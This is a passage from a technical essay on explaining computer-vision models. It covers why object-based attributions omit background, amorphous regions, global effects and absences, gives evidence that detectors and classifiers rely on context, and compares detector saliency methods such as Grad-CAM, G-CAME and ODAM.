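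Effects can also depend on one another. Suppose the wet road adds its 0.40 only when the pedestrian is present. Removing the pedestrian now lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20, so the pedestrian gets 0.60 and the car still gets 0.10. The two objects appear to explain the entire rise, yet with the road masked they would produce a score of only 0.40. If the road were a third unit, the Shapley formula would split the shared 0.40 equally, giving the pedestrian 0.40, the road 0.20 and the car 0.10. Object scores can therefore add up to the full change even when other parts of the image mattered.

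### How regions drop out before scoring

The first cause is that the class list leaves things out. COCO, a widely used set of photographs with labelled objects, has 80 object classes. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) points out that "sky" and "grass" are not among them, although such backgrounds often provide important cues about which objects are present. Solid objects can be missing too. Xu and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to detect a broken tree limb in the middle of the road. They suggest adding such cases to the set of explanations one by one, but someone has to notice each case first.

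Training reinforces the gap because annotators draw boxes only around the objects on the list, and the usual training procedure treats candidate boxes that overlap none of these as background. It therefore penalises a detector for placing a high-confidence box on wet tarmac or an unlabelled tree limb. The feature maps may still respond to the tarmac, but the output cannot represent it.

Next, the confidence threshold removes candidates such as a cyclist who scores 0.45 when the threshold is 0.50. If the decision stage receives only the boxes that passed, an explanation of that stage is correct to leave the cyclist out. The omission is an error if the decision stage uses every box above 0.20 but the display shows only those above 0.50. Anderson and colleagues describe their selection of regions as a "hard" attention mechanism because it keeps a small number of boxes from a very large number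 of possible ones. Regions outside that selection can't receive any weight, whatever the question is.

Detectors also miss objects they were trained to find. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of some COCO photographs and pasted them into others at many positions. In one living room, a Faster R-CNN detector often failed to find a pasted elephant and once labelled it a chair. The elephant also changed the results for objects it did not touch. The detector stopped reporting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

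To measure how often a pasted object changes the detections, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. They matched the boxes before and after each paste and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, 20.6% of positions were affected. Among positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections, 4.5% were affected.

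Non-maximum suppression may be part of the cause. If the pasted object partly hides an object whose box had been suppressing a neighbouring box, that neighbouring box can reappear and suppress another. Rosenfeld and colleagues also note that pasting leaves abrupt edges unlike those in the training images, so such changes may be less common in ordinary photographs.

The same instability affects removal tests. Erasing a pedestrian and rerunning the detector may change the boxes elsewhere in the image, and the pedestrian's score then includes the effect of those changes. Before interpreting the score, an analyst can check for such changes by comparing the boxes detected before and after the erasure.

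### Boxes suit things better than stuff

Longer class lists alone would not solve the problem, because much of an image has no natural bounding box. *COCO-Stuff* (Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2016) adds labels for 91 background classes to the COCO photographs and distinguishes things, such as cars and people, from stuff, such as grass and sky. Things have characteristic shapes and sizes, identifiable parts, and separate, countable instances. Stuff is amorphous, varies greatly in size, and has no distinct parts, since a piece of grass is still grass.

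A bounding box fits most "things" (countable objects) tolerably but "stuff" (amorphous regions such as road or sky) badly. A straight road that narrows towards the horizon is roughly a triangle, and a triangle fills half of its bounding box if its base lies along one side. The other half would contain pavement, houses and parked cars, and the box would also contain everything standing on the road.

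Stuff makes up 69.1% of the labelled pixels in COCO-Stuff and things make up 30.9%. Because the stuff pixels could be irrelevant background, Caesar and colleagues also examined captions people had written for the photographs. They sorted the 600 most frequent nouns by hand, excluding those that didn't name something physical. Stuff accounted for 38.2% of the remaining mentions, so people evidently consider it worth describing. These percentages don't measure how much a model relies on stuff, and measuring that would require separate experiments.

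Stuff can also indicate what a thing is. As Caesar and colleagues point out, a metal thing in the sky is probably an aeroplane, while one in the water is probably a boat. Snowboards in their dataset always appear surrounded by snow. A classifier could therefore recognise a snowboard largely from the snow, but an explanation with only thing boxes would still highlight the board.

The boundary between things and stuff is partly a convention. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) leaves the creator of each dataset to decide which classes count as stuff. A large group of people, for example, can be labelled as many things or as one crowd. Two detectors trained on different datasets may therefore divide the same scene into different units, and explanations based on those units can disagree even when the decision model is the same.

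### Fog, lighting and absence

Some influences, such as fog and dim light, change the whole image, including the pixels inside the object boxes, so no box can isolate them. Saliency maps are also of limited use here, because a map that spreads its scores over the entire frame does not distinguish fog from dim light. An analyst can instead add fog to a clear image and record how the output changes, which gives a score for the fog rather than for any part of the image.

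Absence is harder still. A car may proceed because nobody is on the crossing, and there is no box for nobody. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this kind of influence for the individual neurons of a network. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in the input $x$ and 0 if it is not. A neuron with activation $f$ encodes the absence of the concept if

$$f([x, C=1]) < f([x, C=0])$$

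so that adding the concept lowers the activation. A network can implement this with a negative weight from whatever detects the unwanted concept and a positive input from elsewhere. In one of their illustrations, the evidence for "Irish setter" includes the absence of snouts typical of other breeds. Standard attribution methods score only what the image contains. A photograph of a setter usually contains no spaniel's snout, so they have nothing to mark.

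Hesse and colleagues tested this on a small network they built by hand, so that the right answer was known. One of its outputs responded to left-to-right motion and was suppressed by motion in the opposite direction. Standard attribution did not reveal the suppression. Their modified version computes the attribution for the same output on inputs from other classes. Some of those inputs contain the concept that suppresses the output, which then receives a negative score. They caution that noise can also produce negative scores, so a negative score alone does not show that the output encodes a concept's absence.

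Removal tests also cannot show the effect of objects that are already absent from the image. To find out whether an empty crossing led the car to proceed, an analyst has to insert a pedestrian and see if the decision changes. Only detected objects can be removed, but almost any object could be inserted almost anywhere, so the analyst has to choose which absences to test.

### Background evidence credited to a box

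In the first version of the braking example, the two objects at least receive correct scores. An error that is harder to notice occurs when the decision model uses features pooled from a box, because those features can depend on pixels outside the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that a box is a rectangle, so it also includes background around the object.

They demonstrate both effects on a photograph in which YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Setting every pixel outside the box to zero did not change the label. When they also zeroed the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Replacing the pixels outside the box with random values then changed it to "dog". A single image cannot show how common such errors are, but this one shows that the label on a box can depend on pixels outside the object. An explanation that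 cites only "the zebra" would omit the background's effect on the label.

In ordinary convolutional networks, most of the influence from outside the box probably comes from nearby. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the width of the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the width of the area with appreciable influence grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 10 layers to 40 would therefore only double the width of the influential area. A pedestrian's features are thus more likely to contain information about the road around the feet than about a distant patch of sky.

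Some detectors deliberately mix distant evidence into each box's features. The driving detector in *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) joins each box's own features to a local context vector and a global context vector that all boxes share, then predicts the class and the box from the combination. If a later decision stage used these combined features, it would receive the global vector through every box, and a score for any one box would partly reflect that vector.

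The driving model of Xu and colleagues also attaches its whole-scene features to those of each candidate object. Replacing the learned selection with ten random objects lowered the F1 score on the actions only from 0.734 to 0.709. The learned selection improved the decisions, but most of the performance did not depend on it.

In the additive version of the braking example, suppose that 0.15 of the road's 0.40 contribution reaches the decision through features pooled from the pedestrian's box. Deleting those features lowers the score by 0.35, so the two objects now seem to account for 0.45 of the 0.70 rise, or 64%. The explanation looks more complete, but it overstates the pedestrian's importance even more, since the pedestrian's share after rescaling is 78%.

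An analyst can estimate the size of this error by keeping the box fixed and changing the pixels first inside the pedestrian's outline, then in the rest of the box, and finally just outside it. If the second or third change alters the decision, the box's score includes background evidence. Eisenberg and colleagues prevent much of this mixing of object and background evidence by encoding each segment with everything else masked.

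### What the remedies recover

The simplest remedy is to give the detector labels for stuff. *Stacked Cross Attention for Image-Text Matching* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2018) matches photographs with sentences using a detector that Anderson and colleagues trained on Visual Genome. The detector's classes include "sky", "grass" and "building", which Lee and colleagues describe as stuff that is difficult to localise. It also learned attributes such as "furry", so its training covers some textures. A similar detector could label a wet road.

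Overlap between boxes then becomes a problem. In the additive braking example, a box around the road would also contain the pedestrian and the car. Masking that box would lower the output by 0.70, while masking the pedestrian and the car separately would lower it by 0.20 and 0.10. These three scores add up to 1.00, although the whole image raised the output by only 0.70. The road's score is too high because it includes the other two.

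Segmenting the whole image avoids the overlap. In panoptic segmentation, as Kirillov and colleagues define it, each pixel receives one class and one instance number, so no two segments can share a pixel. A panoptic explanation of the example would assign the road its score of 0.40, and the three scores would add up to 0.70. The engineer still could not learn from it that wetness was the reason, because the class is "road" in any weather. All pixels of a stuff class such as road also count as one instance, so a puddle in the car's own lane and dry tarmac across the junction would get the same score.

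Real labels also fall short of full coverage. Kirillov and colleagues allow a "void" label for pixels that are ambiguous or outside the class list. In COCO-Stuff, 6% of pixels remained unlabelled even with 171 classes, and when several annotators labelled the same images, their labels agreed on average 73.6% of the time. Caesar and colleagues also tested a segmentation network, DeepLab V2, which reached a mean IoU of 43.6% on things but 24.0% on stuff. That network is now old, but the result contradicts the earlier belief that stuff is generally easier to segment.

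In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) show how coverage affects an explanation's test results. They trained a classifier to distinguish street photographs from France, India and Japan, and it reached 87.4% accuracy on the test set. To explain a prediction, they computed a saliency map, divided the image into segments and selected the segments with high saliency. They then masked those segments and measured the loss of accuracy.

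The segmentation model SAM2 did poorly in this test. Durrieu and colleagues suggest that it produced too few segments, which covered too little of the image. Its successor, SAM3, produced many more segments and did better. They gave SAM3 about 200 concepts that a language model had extracted from a guidebook for the geography game GeoGuessr. In every configuration, masking the chosen regions reduced accuracy more than masking random regions that covered a similar share of the image. But some of the resulting elements were amorphous or covered only part of a structure. The method also turned each segment into a slightly enlarged rectangle, which added back some of the surroundings.

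Open-vocabulary detectors search for whatever a text names, so they are not limited to a fixed list of classes. An engineer who suspects the road can ask for "wet road" or "puddle", but a person or program still has to supply the words. In the system of Eisenberg and colleagues, the detector searches only for concepts that CLIP picked for the image. The researchers acknowledge that missed regions and missing concepts limit how complete the explanation can be. They also describe each contribution as relative to the other segments that the system retained, so the rescaling problem remains for anything it failed to retain.

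The last remedy is to treat all pixels outside the boxes as one additional unit, "everything else", and mask it like any other, without having to name what it contains. This takes a few extra runs of the model. In the braking example, the unit receives 0.40, more than both objects combined. The engineer would know that the object list omits the largest influence, but not whether it was the road, the sky or an undetected cyclist.

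Eisenberg and colleagues ran a related test on 1,000 Waterbirds images, where backgrounds can mislead the classifier. With all the segments, average accuracy was 84.7% and accuracy on the worst group of images was 70.5%. Using only the combined foreground gave 84.1% and 78.1%, and using only the remaining background gave 61.3% and 30.3%. Removing the background lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 7.6 points. These results are for a whole dataset, but an analyst can make the same comparison for one image by recording how the classifier's output changes.

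A single background unit can also hide influences that offset each other. If a wet road adds 0.40 to the braking score and a green light outside the boxes subtracts 0.35, "everything else" gets only 0.05. Dividing the background into a few large patches, which need no class names, would reveal both influences. Masking the background removes only part of the effect of fog, because fog also covers the pixels inside the boxes.

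### When the decision stage receives only a list

For one type of system, there is a good reply to all of this. Suppose the decision stage $g$ receives a finished list of objects and nothing else. If two images $x$ and $x'$ give the same list, then

$$D(x) = D(x') \;\Rightarrow\; g(D(x)) = g(D(x'))$$

and the decision must be the same, however different the roads or the weather. The objects then explain $g$ completely. No background is missing from the explanation, because none reached the stage that it describes.

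Xu and colleagues describe the trade-off in such pipelines. An intermediate step can lose information about the image but cannot add any, according to the data processing theorem from information theory. But an investigator can examine each module separately to find which one failed, and a complete explanation of the decision stage is valuable for this. If the list was correct and the car still failed to brake, the fault lies in $g$, and the object scores may help to locate it.

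The reply does not cover the detector. In another invented case, the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.62 in clear weather and 0.41 in fog, and the threshold is 0.50. In fog the list is empty, $g$ returns "continue", and an explanation of $g$ correctly shows that the list contained no objects. The investigator needs to know why the pedestrian was missing from the list, which requires examining the image. Even with a lower threshold, fog could affect $g$ if the list includes confidence scores. A drop from 0.62 to 0.41 might lead to less braking, and the explanation would show this only as a smaller contribution from the pedestrian.

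In many systems, the detector passes on more than a list of objects. The models of Anderson and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues use region features, which also carry background evidence that such a list leaves out. An engineer should therefore check exactly what the detector passes on before relying on object scores. If it passes on only a list, object scores can explain the decision stage, but each detection or missing detection needs a separate explanation whose units cover the whole image.

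## Evidence that vision models use what lies outside objects

Leaving the background out of an explanation does little harm if the model ignores the background. To test this, researchers keep an object fixed, change its surroundings and record how the model's output changes. Most models' outputs do change, but how much depends heavily on the backgrounds chosen.

### Swapping the background behind an object

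*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tests five object detectors on altered COCO photographs. The main experiment uses 1,079 photographs that each contain one labelled object, such as a bus, a cow or a chair. Software cuts out each object and pastes it onto 30 backgrounds, chosen to contain no detectable objects, from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. To hide the seams, the software trims and softens the object's outline, matches its brightness to the new scene and blurs it slightly.

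The 30 backgrounds range from scenes where the object rarely appears to scenes where it is common. The researchers measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

Here $P(o)$ is the fraction of images that contain object $o$, $P(p)$ is the fraction that show scene type $p$, and $P(o,p)$ is the fraction that contain both. NPMI is 1 if the object and the scene only occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and −1 if they never occur together. Suppose 5% of images contain a boat, 2% show a harbour and 1% show a harbour with a boat. If boats and harbours were independent, 0.1% of images would show both, so the pair is ten times as common as expected by chance and its NPMI is 0.5. In the paper's data, pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

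The table compares each detector's results on the new backgrounds with its results on the original photographs. Average precision (AP) accounts for both missed objects and false detections. A relative AP of 1 means no loss.

| | Relative AP | Missed objects | False detections | Boxes returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 0.89 | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| YOLO26M (one-stage) | 0.93 | +159% | −48% | −36% |
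| Deformable DETR (transformer) | 0.81 | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE-L (transformer) | 0.87 | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| RF-DETR-L (transformer) | 0.78 | +184% | −53% | −43% |

AP fell by only between 7% and 22%, partly because the detectors also made fewer false detections. The increases in missed objects look large because they are relative to a starting rate that may be low. For example, a detector that missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a 227% increase.

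Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only some of the missed objects, because changing the background can leave an object with no well-placed candidate box at all. In the fifth of pairings with the lowest NPMI, the share of objects with a well-placed candidate box with a confidence of at least 0.01 fell by 22.5%. Where a candidate remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3% on average.

Detection was best at moderate NPMI. The share of objects with a candidate fell by 3.6% in the middle fifth of pairings and by 9.9% in the highest fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues conjecture that in a very familiar setting, a pasted object may violate what the detector has learned about lighting, scale or position. The pattern also appeared when they sorted 36,335 objects in unedited COCO images by NPMI. AP was 23% to 35% lower in the bottom fifth than in the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower in the top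 fifth. These images have no editing artefacts, but each fifth contains different objects, which may not be equally hard to detect.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The averages in the table give equal weight to every part of the NPMI scale, although most real pairings fall near its middle. When the researchers instead chose backgrounds by raw co-occurrence frequency, three of the five detectors missed slightly fewer objects than on the original images, though all five still returned at least 30% fewer boxes. In a test that included photographs with several objects, misses rose by 24% to 72%.

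### How much retraining recovers

Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained YOLO26M on the 118,000 COCO training images plus about 11,000 altered ones. They trained eight versions, each with a different kind of alteration, and all eight missed fewer objects on 990 unaltered test images than a version retrained on COCO alone. Adding images with swapped backgrounds reduced misses by 17.7% and raised AP from 0.877 to 0.899.

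For every version, AP and the number of missed objects per image add up to exactly 1, which suggests that this AP is the share of objects found. The retrained versions also returned 22% to 36% more boxes, which may partly explain why they found more objects.

On swapped backgrounds, the same version raised relative AP only from 0.346 to 0.385, closing about 6% of the gap to the original photographs. Both figures are far below the 0.93 in the table, so the two tests are evidently not comparable. The paper also reports that this version gained 11.3 points on alterations absent from its training, but the baseline's average includes background swaps, its worst result by far, and the retrained version's average does not. Over the four alterations included in both averages, the baseline scored 0.872 and the retrained version 0.879. Retraining on swapped backgrounds seems to help with ordinary photographs,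 but it removes little of the dependence on background.

### Context in ordinary photographs

A simpler approach is to compare a detector's accuracy on photographs with and without certain surroundings. Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, fine-tuned YOLOv8 to detect six kinds of emergency vehicle, using 394 pictures from Google Images. They counted correct detections by hand on four test sets of 43 images each.

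| Test set | Vehicles found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34 of 54 | 63.00% |
| At least one person in every image | 25 of 45 | 55.56% |
| At least one building in every image | 40 of 48 | 83.33% |
| At least one person and one building | 38 of 58 | 65.52% |

Vonder Haar and colleagues conclude that buildings contributed strongly to correct detections, but their design cannot establish this because each test set contains different photographs. Pictures with buildings may also show the vehicles closer up or in better light. The random selection also contains buildings, since the researchers chose to study buildings and people because both were common in the training images. If buildings help by 20 points, it is odd that the set with both people and buildings gained only 2.5. With about 50 vehicles per set, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the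 method requires no access to the model and gives a useful first hint, which an engineer could follow up by erasing the buildings from the same photographs and running the detector again.

The wider literature treats context mainly as something to exploit. In *Context in object detection*, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 265 publications. They describe context as most helpful when an object's own pixels provide little information because the object is small, blurred or partly hidden. A keyboard in a poor photograph is hard to identify alone but easy to identify below a monitor and beside a mouse. They also warn that relying only on the scene as a whole can cause confusion, since a dog may appear in a park or a bedroom.

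The review covers detectors designed to use context, so it is weaker evidence about detectors in general. It also counts nearby objects and an object's own parts as context, along with non-object regions. An object-based explanation can therefore include some context, such as the monitor beside the keyboard.

### Images whose evidence is not an object

In some fields, a model may have no particular object to find. Remote-sensing scene classification assigns one label, such as "forest" or "agriculture", to a whole satellite or aerial image. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Huang and Hu, 2026) defines the task by the image's "holistic content rather than individual pixels or objects". A forest image may contain thousands of trees, but no single tree determines the label.

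Before deep learning, programmers wrote the features for this task by hand. One texture measure, the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, counts how often two brightness values occur at a set distance and direction. Ploughed rows and a tree canopy give different counts. Spectral measures use colour histograms or ratios between wavelength bands, which Huang and Hu describe as particularly valuable for telling vegetation, water and soil apart. These methods show that texture and spectrum carry information about the label, but a neural network learns its own features and may not use the same ones.

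Multispectral satellites record near-infrared light as well as visible colours, and every pixel has a value in every band. If a classifier relies on the near-infrared band across the whole image, a list of regions cannot express this, however good the segmentation. The analyst would have to perturb one band at a time across the whole image.

Ecological images usually contain an object of interest, but the model may also use its surroundings. Bent and colleagues trained a model to outline whales in drone photographs and explained its output with LIME. In one image, the whales received the highest scores, but the disturbed water around one of them also influenced the output. In another, an object at the edge of the frame received a high score and produced a false detection. A boat in a third image had almost no influence.

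Bent and colleagues also tested a seal detector by replacing seals with generated ice. The detections disappeared, which they take as evidence that the model uses the seal's shape and texture rather than the broad context. The test shows that the seal was necessary, but a detector that required both a seal and the surrounding ice would give the same result. Testing for this requires the reverse edit, keeping the seal and changing the ice. In one case, the detector still reported a seal after the researchers replaced it with a boat. They attribute this to edges and textures that boats and seals share, but the ice around the boat had not changed and may have contributed.

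A model's reliance on habitat can go unnoticed until the model is used in a new place. Bent and colleagues cite earlier work in which camera-trap wildlife classifiers lost much of their accuracy in new regions, often because they had learned background features. Their seal photographs all come from one site in Glacier Bay, so testing on images from that site could not reveal this problem.

### Earlier experiments on backgrounds and a watermark

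In the best-known case of a misleading cue, from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a model-specific method that passes the output score backwards through the model to the pixels, and found that the classifier was using the tag. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a car, the output changed from "car" to "horse". For the tagged horse pictures, an explanation made only of detected objects would have attributed the output to the horse instead of the tag.

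A year later, *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured reliance on backgrounds more systematically. The study grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated each object from its background. Models trained and tested on backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain useful information about the class, but an ordinary model may not use all of it. Classifiers trained on complete ImageNet photographs scored only 12% to 21% on the same kind of background images.

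For ordinary models, the more relevant experiment pastes each object onto a new background. The results for a ResNet-50, a standard CNN trained on ImageNet, show why the choice of comparison matters:

| Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.2% |
| Taken from another image of the same class | 82.3% |
| Taken from an image of a random class | 76.3% |

Of the 19.9 points lost between the first and last rows, Xiao and colleagues attribute only 6.0 to dependence on the background's class. The other 13.9 are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, probably in large part because cutting and pasting damages the image. The loss attributed to the background's class was 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet-trained models and 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine classes alone.

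They also searched for the most harmful backgrounds and, for 87.5% of the objects, found at least one that made the model output the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, so we can infer little from it about how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 classifiers, including transformers and CLIP. They ranked the backgrounds by how much the class of the original photograph differs from that of the pasted object, based on the similarity of the two classes' weights in trained classifiers. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs to the least similar, with a decline in every model. When the object was removed and the gap filled in, six representative models still named the exact class, from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 13.3% of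 the time.

This steady decline seems to conflict with the mid-range peak in ContextShift, but the two scales measure different things. NPMI records which objects and scenes occur together, whereas Bersch and colleagues measure how similar two classes are according to a classifier. When they ranked the same classes by other measures, such as distance in a dictionary-like hierarchy, the curves changed shape. The tasks also differ because a classifier must always give an answer, while a detector may return nothing.

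Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal workings of one transformer. In some of its errors, many image patches supported the correct object even though the final output was wrong. A heat map of patch-level evidence could therefore highlight the object even when the background determined the output.

### Useful context and misleading shortcuts

Reliance on surroundings is not always a fault. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a shortcut as an unintended cue that a model uses instead of the relevant features, so whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task as well as on the model. Using shortcuts is usually called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand language but was reading its questioners' faces.

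The background gives an object classifier only indirect evidence. A road makes a car more likely in most places where someone might use the model, whereas a source tag makes a horse more likely only in one collection of photographs. Many cues fall between these two. For example, relying on snow helps a model identify a snowboard on a mountain but can mislead it when the snowboard is in a shop. Ignoring all background cues can also reduce accuracy. When Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on objects with random backgrounds, it became much more robust to background changes but less accurate on the original photographs.

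A wet road is direct evidence for a braking decision because it lengthens the stopping distance. Soil and vegetation are likewise direct evidence for the label "agriculture" in a satellite image. A model that ignored such evidence would be worse at its task.

An explanation should reveal both useful context and shortcuts, which it can do only if its units include them. It cannot distinguish between the two, because a heat map that marks the road looks the same whether or not the road is a sound reason for the prediction. Distinguishing them requires knowing where people will use the model. High accuracy does not show that a cue is sound either, because test images from the same source as the training images tend to contain the same cues. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes later work on Clever Hans effects that common benchmarks fail to detect.

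### What a fall in accuracy says about one prediction

Accuracy is measured over a set of images, so a drop in accuracy does not identify which images a background change affected. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and the change lowers this to 80, at least ten answers went from right to wrong, but there may have been 15 such changes and five in the other direction. The change may also have altered the classifier's scores on other images without changing its answers. Bersch and colleagues found that some backgrounds, more often human-made settings than natural ones, reverse the average trend, so that accuracy rises as the object becomes less related to the scene.

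Xiao and colleagues examined images one at a time and estimate that about 35% required their background, meaning that the classifier was right about the full photograph but wrong about the same object on a random background. Some of these errors may come from the pasting or the new background rather than the loss of the original one. A different random background might also have changed whether an image counted as requiring its own.

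An invented example shows how these possibilities differ. A classifier sees the same sheep in four settings:

| Background | Probability of "sheep" |
|---|---|
| Original pasture | 0.90 |
| Another pasture | 0.85 |
| Plain grey | 0.80 |
| City street | 0.30 |

With grey in place of the scenery, the classifier still gives 0.80. This suggests that most of the 0.60 drop on the street background comes from the street, which supports other classes, and not from the loss of the grass. An analyst who tried only the street might conclude that the original prediction relied mostly on grass. Grey is also an unusual background and may have effects of its own, so it is worth trying several neutral fillings.

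An unchanged output is equally hard to interpret, because either the sheep or the pasture alone might be enough to produce the answer, as with the pedestrian and the cyclist in the earlier braking example. To explain a particular prediction, an analyst has to change the object and the background in that image, both separately and together.

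## Explanation methods tied to a detector's architecture

Changing the object and the background separately requires a new run of the model for every edit. Methods that use a detector's gradients or attention weights usually need only one run, sometimes followed by one backward pass. Their saliency maps can in principle score any part of the image, but most versions designed for detectors include a step that concentrates the map on the detected object.

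### Why Grad-CAM marks every person

Grad-CAM, which weights feature maps by averaged gradients, was designed for classifiers. For a class score $Y_c$ and the feature maps $A_k$ of one convolutional layer, the weights and the final map are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A_{ijk}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ijk}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of locations in a map. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains.

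A classifier has one score for "person" in the whole image, but a detector has a separate score for each box. Suppose a feature map is a single row of ten cells, with a value of 1 in cells 2 and 9, where two people stand, and 0 elsewhere. The score of the left-hand box depends only on cell 2, with a gradient of 0.5. The gradient averaged over all ten cells is 0.05, and multiplying the whole map by 0.05 gives both people the same value, so the result no longer shows which person the box belongs to.

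*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows this failure with FCOS, a one-stage detector. The Grad-CAM map for one detected person highlights everyone in the picture. On COCO, the map's highest point fell inside the explained object's box in only 26.7% of cases.

### G-CAME puts a mask around the object

*G-CAME* restores the missing location in four steps, here for the one-stage detector YOLOX:

1. Compute the gradient of the detection's class score with respect to the last feature maps before the output. The final layer computes each prediction from a single cell, so the gradient is nonzero in only one cell, which marks the object's centre.
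2. Average the gradient over each map and use the result as that map's weight, as in Grad-CAM.
3. Multiply each weighted map by a Gaussian mask centred on the cell from the first step.
4. Add up the maps and set negative values to zero.

With $(i_t, j_t)$ for the central cell, the mask and the final map are, in simplified notation,

$$G_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-i_t)^2+(j-j_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k G_{ij}\,\alpha_k A_{ijk}\Big)$$

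The published formula treats maps with positive and negative weights separately, then subtracts the negative group from the positive one. It is unclear from the formula whether the negative weights keep their sign. If they do, subtracting them turns evidence against the object into evidence for it.

The mask multiplies scores by 0.61 at a distance of one $\sigma$ from the centre, by 0.14 at two and by 0.01 at three. In the ten-cell example, with a $\sigma$ of one cell, the second person practically disappears, along with everything else at that distance. Suppose a detector recognises a boat partly from the water, and a patch of water four $\sigma$ away has five times the score of the boat's centre before masking. After masking, the patch has less than 0.2% of the centre's score. A low score far from the object therefore does not show whether the detector used that region.

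Scores near the centre should also be interpreted with care, because only the central cell contributes to this detection's class score after the chosen layer. The shape of the highlighted patch comes from the feature values and the mask, not from a measurement of each cell's influence. The formula for $\sigma$ uses the size of the average gradient and the ratio between the image and the feature map, but not the size of the predicted box.

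The 2023 paper compares G-CAME on COCO with D-RISE, the masking method for detectors, which used 4,000 random masks per image:

| YOLOX on COCO | G-CAME | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point inside the box (pointing game) | 98% | 86% |
| Share of the map's energy inside the box | 67.1% | 18.4% |
| The same share for tiny objects | 26.1% | 0.9% |
| Fall in confidence after masking the top 20% of pixels | 36.8% | 42.3% |
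| Seconds per explanation | 0.435 | 252 |

Tiny objects are those whose box covers at most 0.5% of the image. A uniform map would put at most 0.5% of its energy there, so D-RISE's maps were barely more specific than a uniform one. But G-CAME's Gaussian mask gives it a large advantage on every measure of location, whatever the detector relied on. The confidence test is the only one in the table that measures the detector's response, and D-RISE did better on it. *G-CAME* argues that removing pixels penalises methods whose maps form connected regions, because the edges of an object reveal more than its middle. That may explain some of the gap, but the result gives no reason to think that G-CAME's tidier maps are more faithful.

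In another test, replacing trained weights in YOLOX with random ones changed the maps. This shows that the maps depend on the model, which is a minimum requirement for an explanation.

### ODAM keeps a weight for every location

ODAM separates the two people without a mask. Instead of averaging the gradient over a whole feature map, it keeps the gradient at each location:

$$H^{(p)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y^{(p)}}{\partial A_k}\Big)\odot A_k\Big)$$

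Here $Y^{(p)}$ is any one number from detection $p$, and $\Phi$ smooths the gradient over a small neighbourhood because raw gradients are noisy. In the ten-cell example, the weight before smoothing is 0.5 in cell 2 and 0 in cell 9, so only the left-hand person gets a score. If the detection also depended on water in cell 6, the water would keep its score, since ODAM does not reduce scores with distance.

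Because $Y^{(p)}$ can be any differentiable output, Zhao and Chan compute one map for the class and one for each edge of the box. The class maps tend to highlight the centre of the object, while the edge maps tend to highlight its extremities. In two faulty detections of a surfboard, the right edge of the box was misplaced. The maps for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one case and, in the other, the sea horizon, which no list of detected objects would have included.

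Each edge position is a number rather than a class, so these maps also show how the method handles regression. In FCOS, a larger value moves the edge outwards, so the ReLU keeps the features that expand the box and removes those that shrink it. When ten people ranked four versions of the edge maps, they preferred the expanding version, with an average rank of 2.06, and put the shrinking version last, at 3.01. Explaining a steering angle would require both the features that raise the value and those that lower it, since one set pushes the car left and the other right.

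The next table compares the methods on FCOS. The first four columns come from well-detected objects in COCO. The deletion and insertion figures are average confidence scores in percent. The last column comes from a user study with photographs of crowds.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point inside the box | Energy inside the box | Users who found the right person |
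|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6% | 17.4% | 60.7% |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9% | 73.1% | 94.0% |
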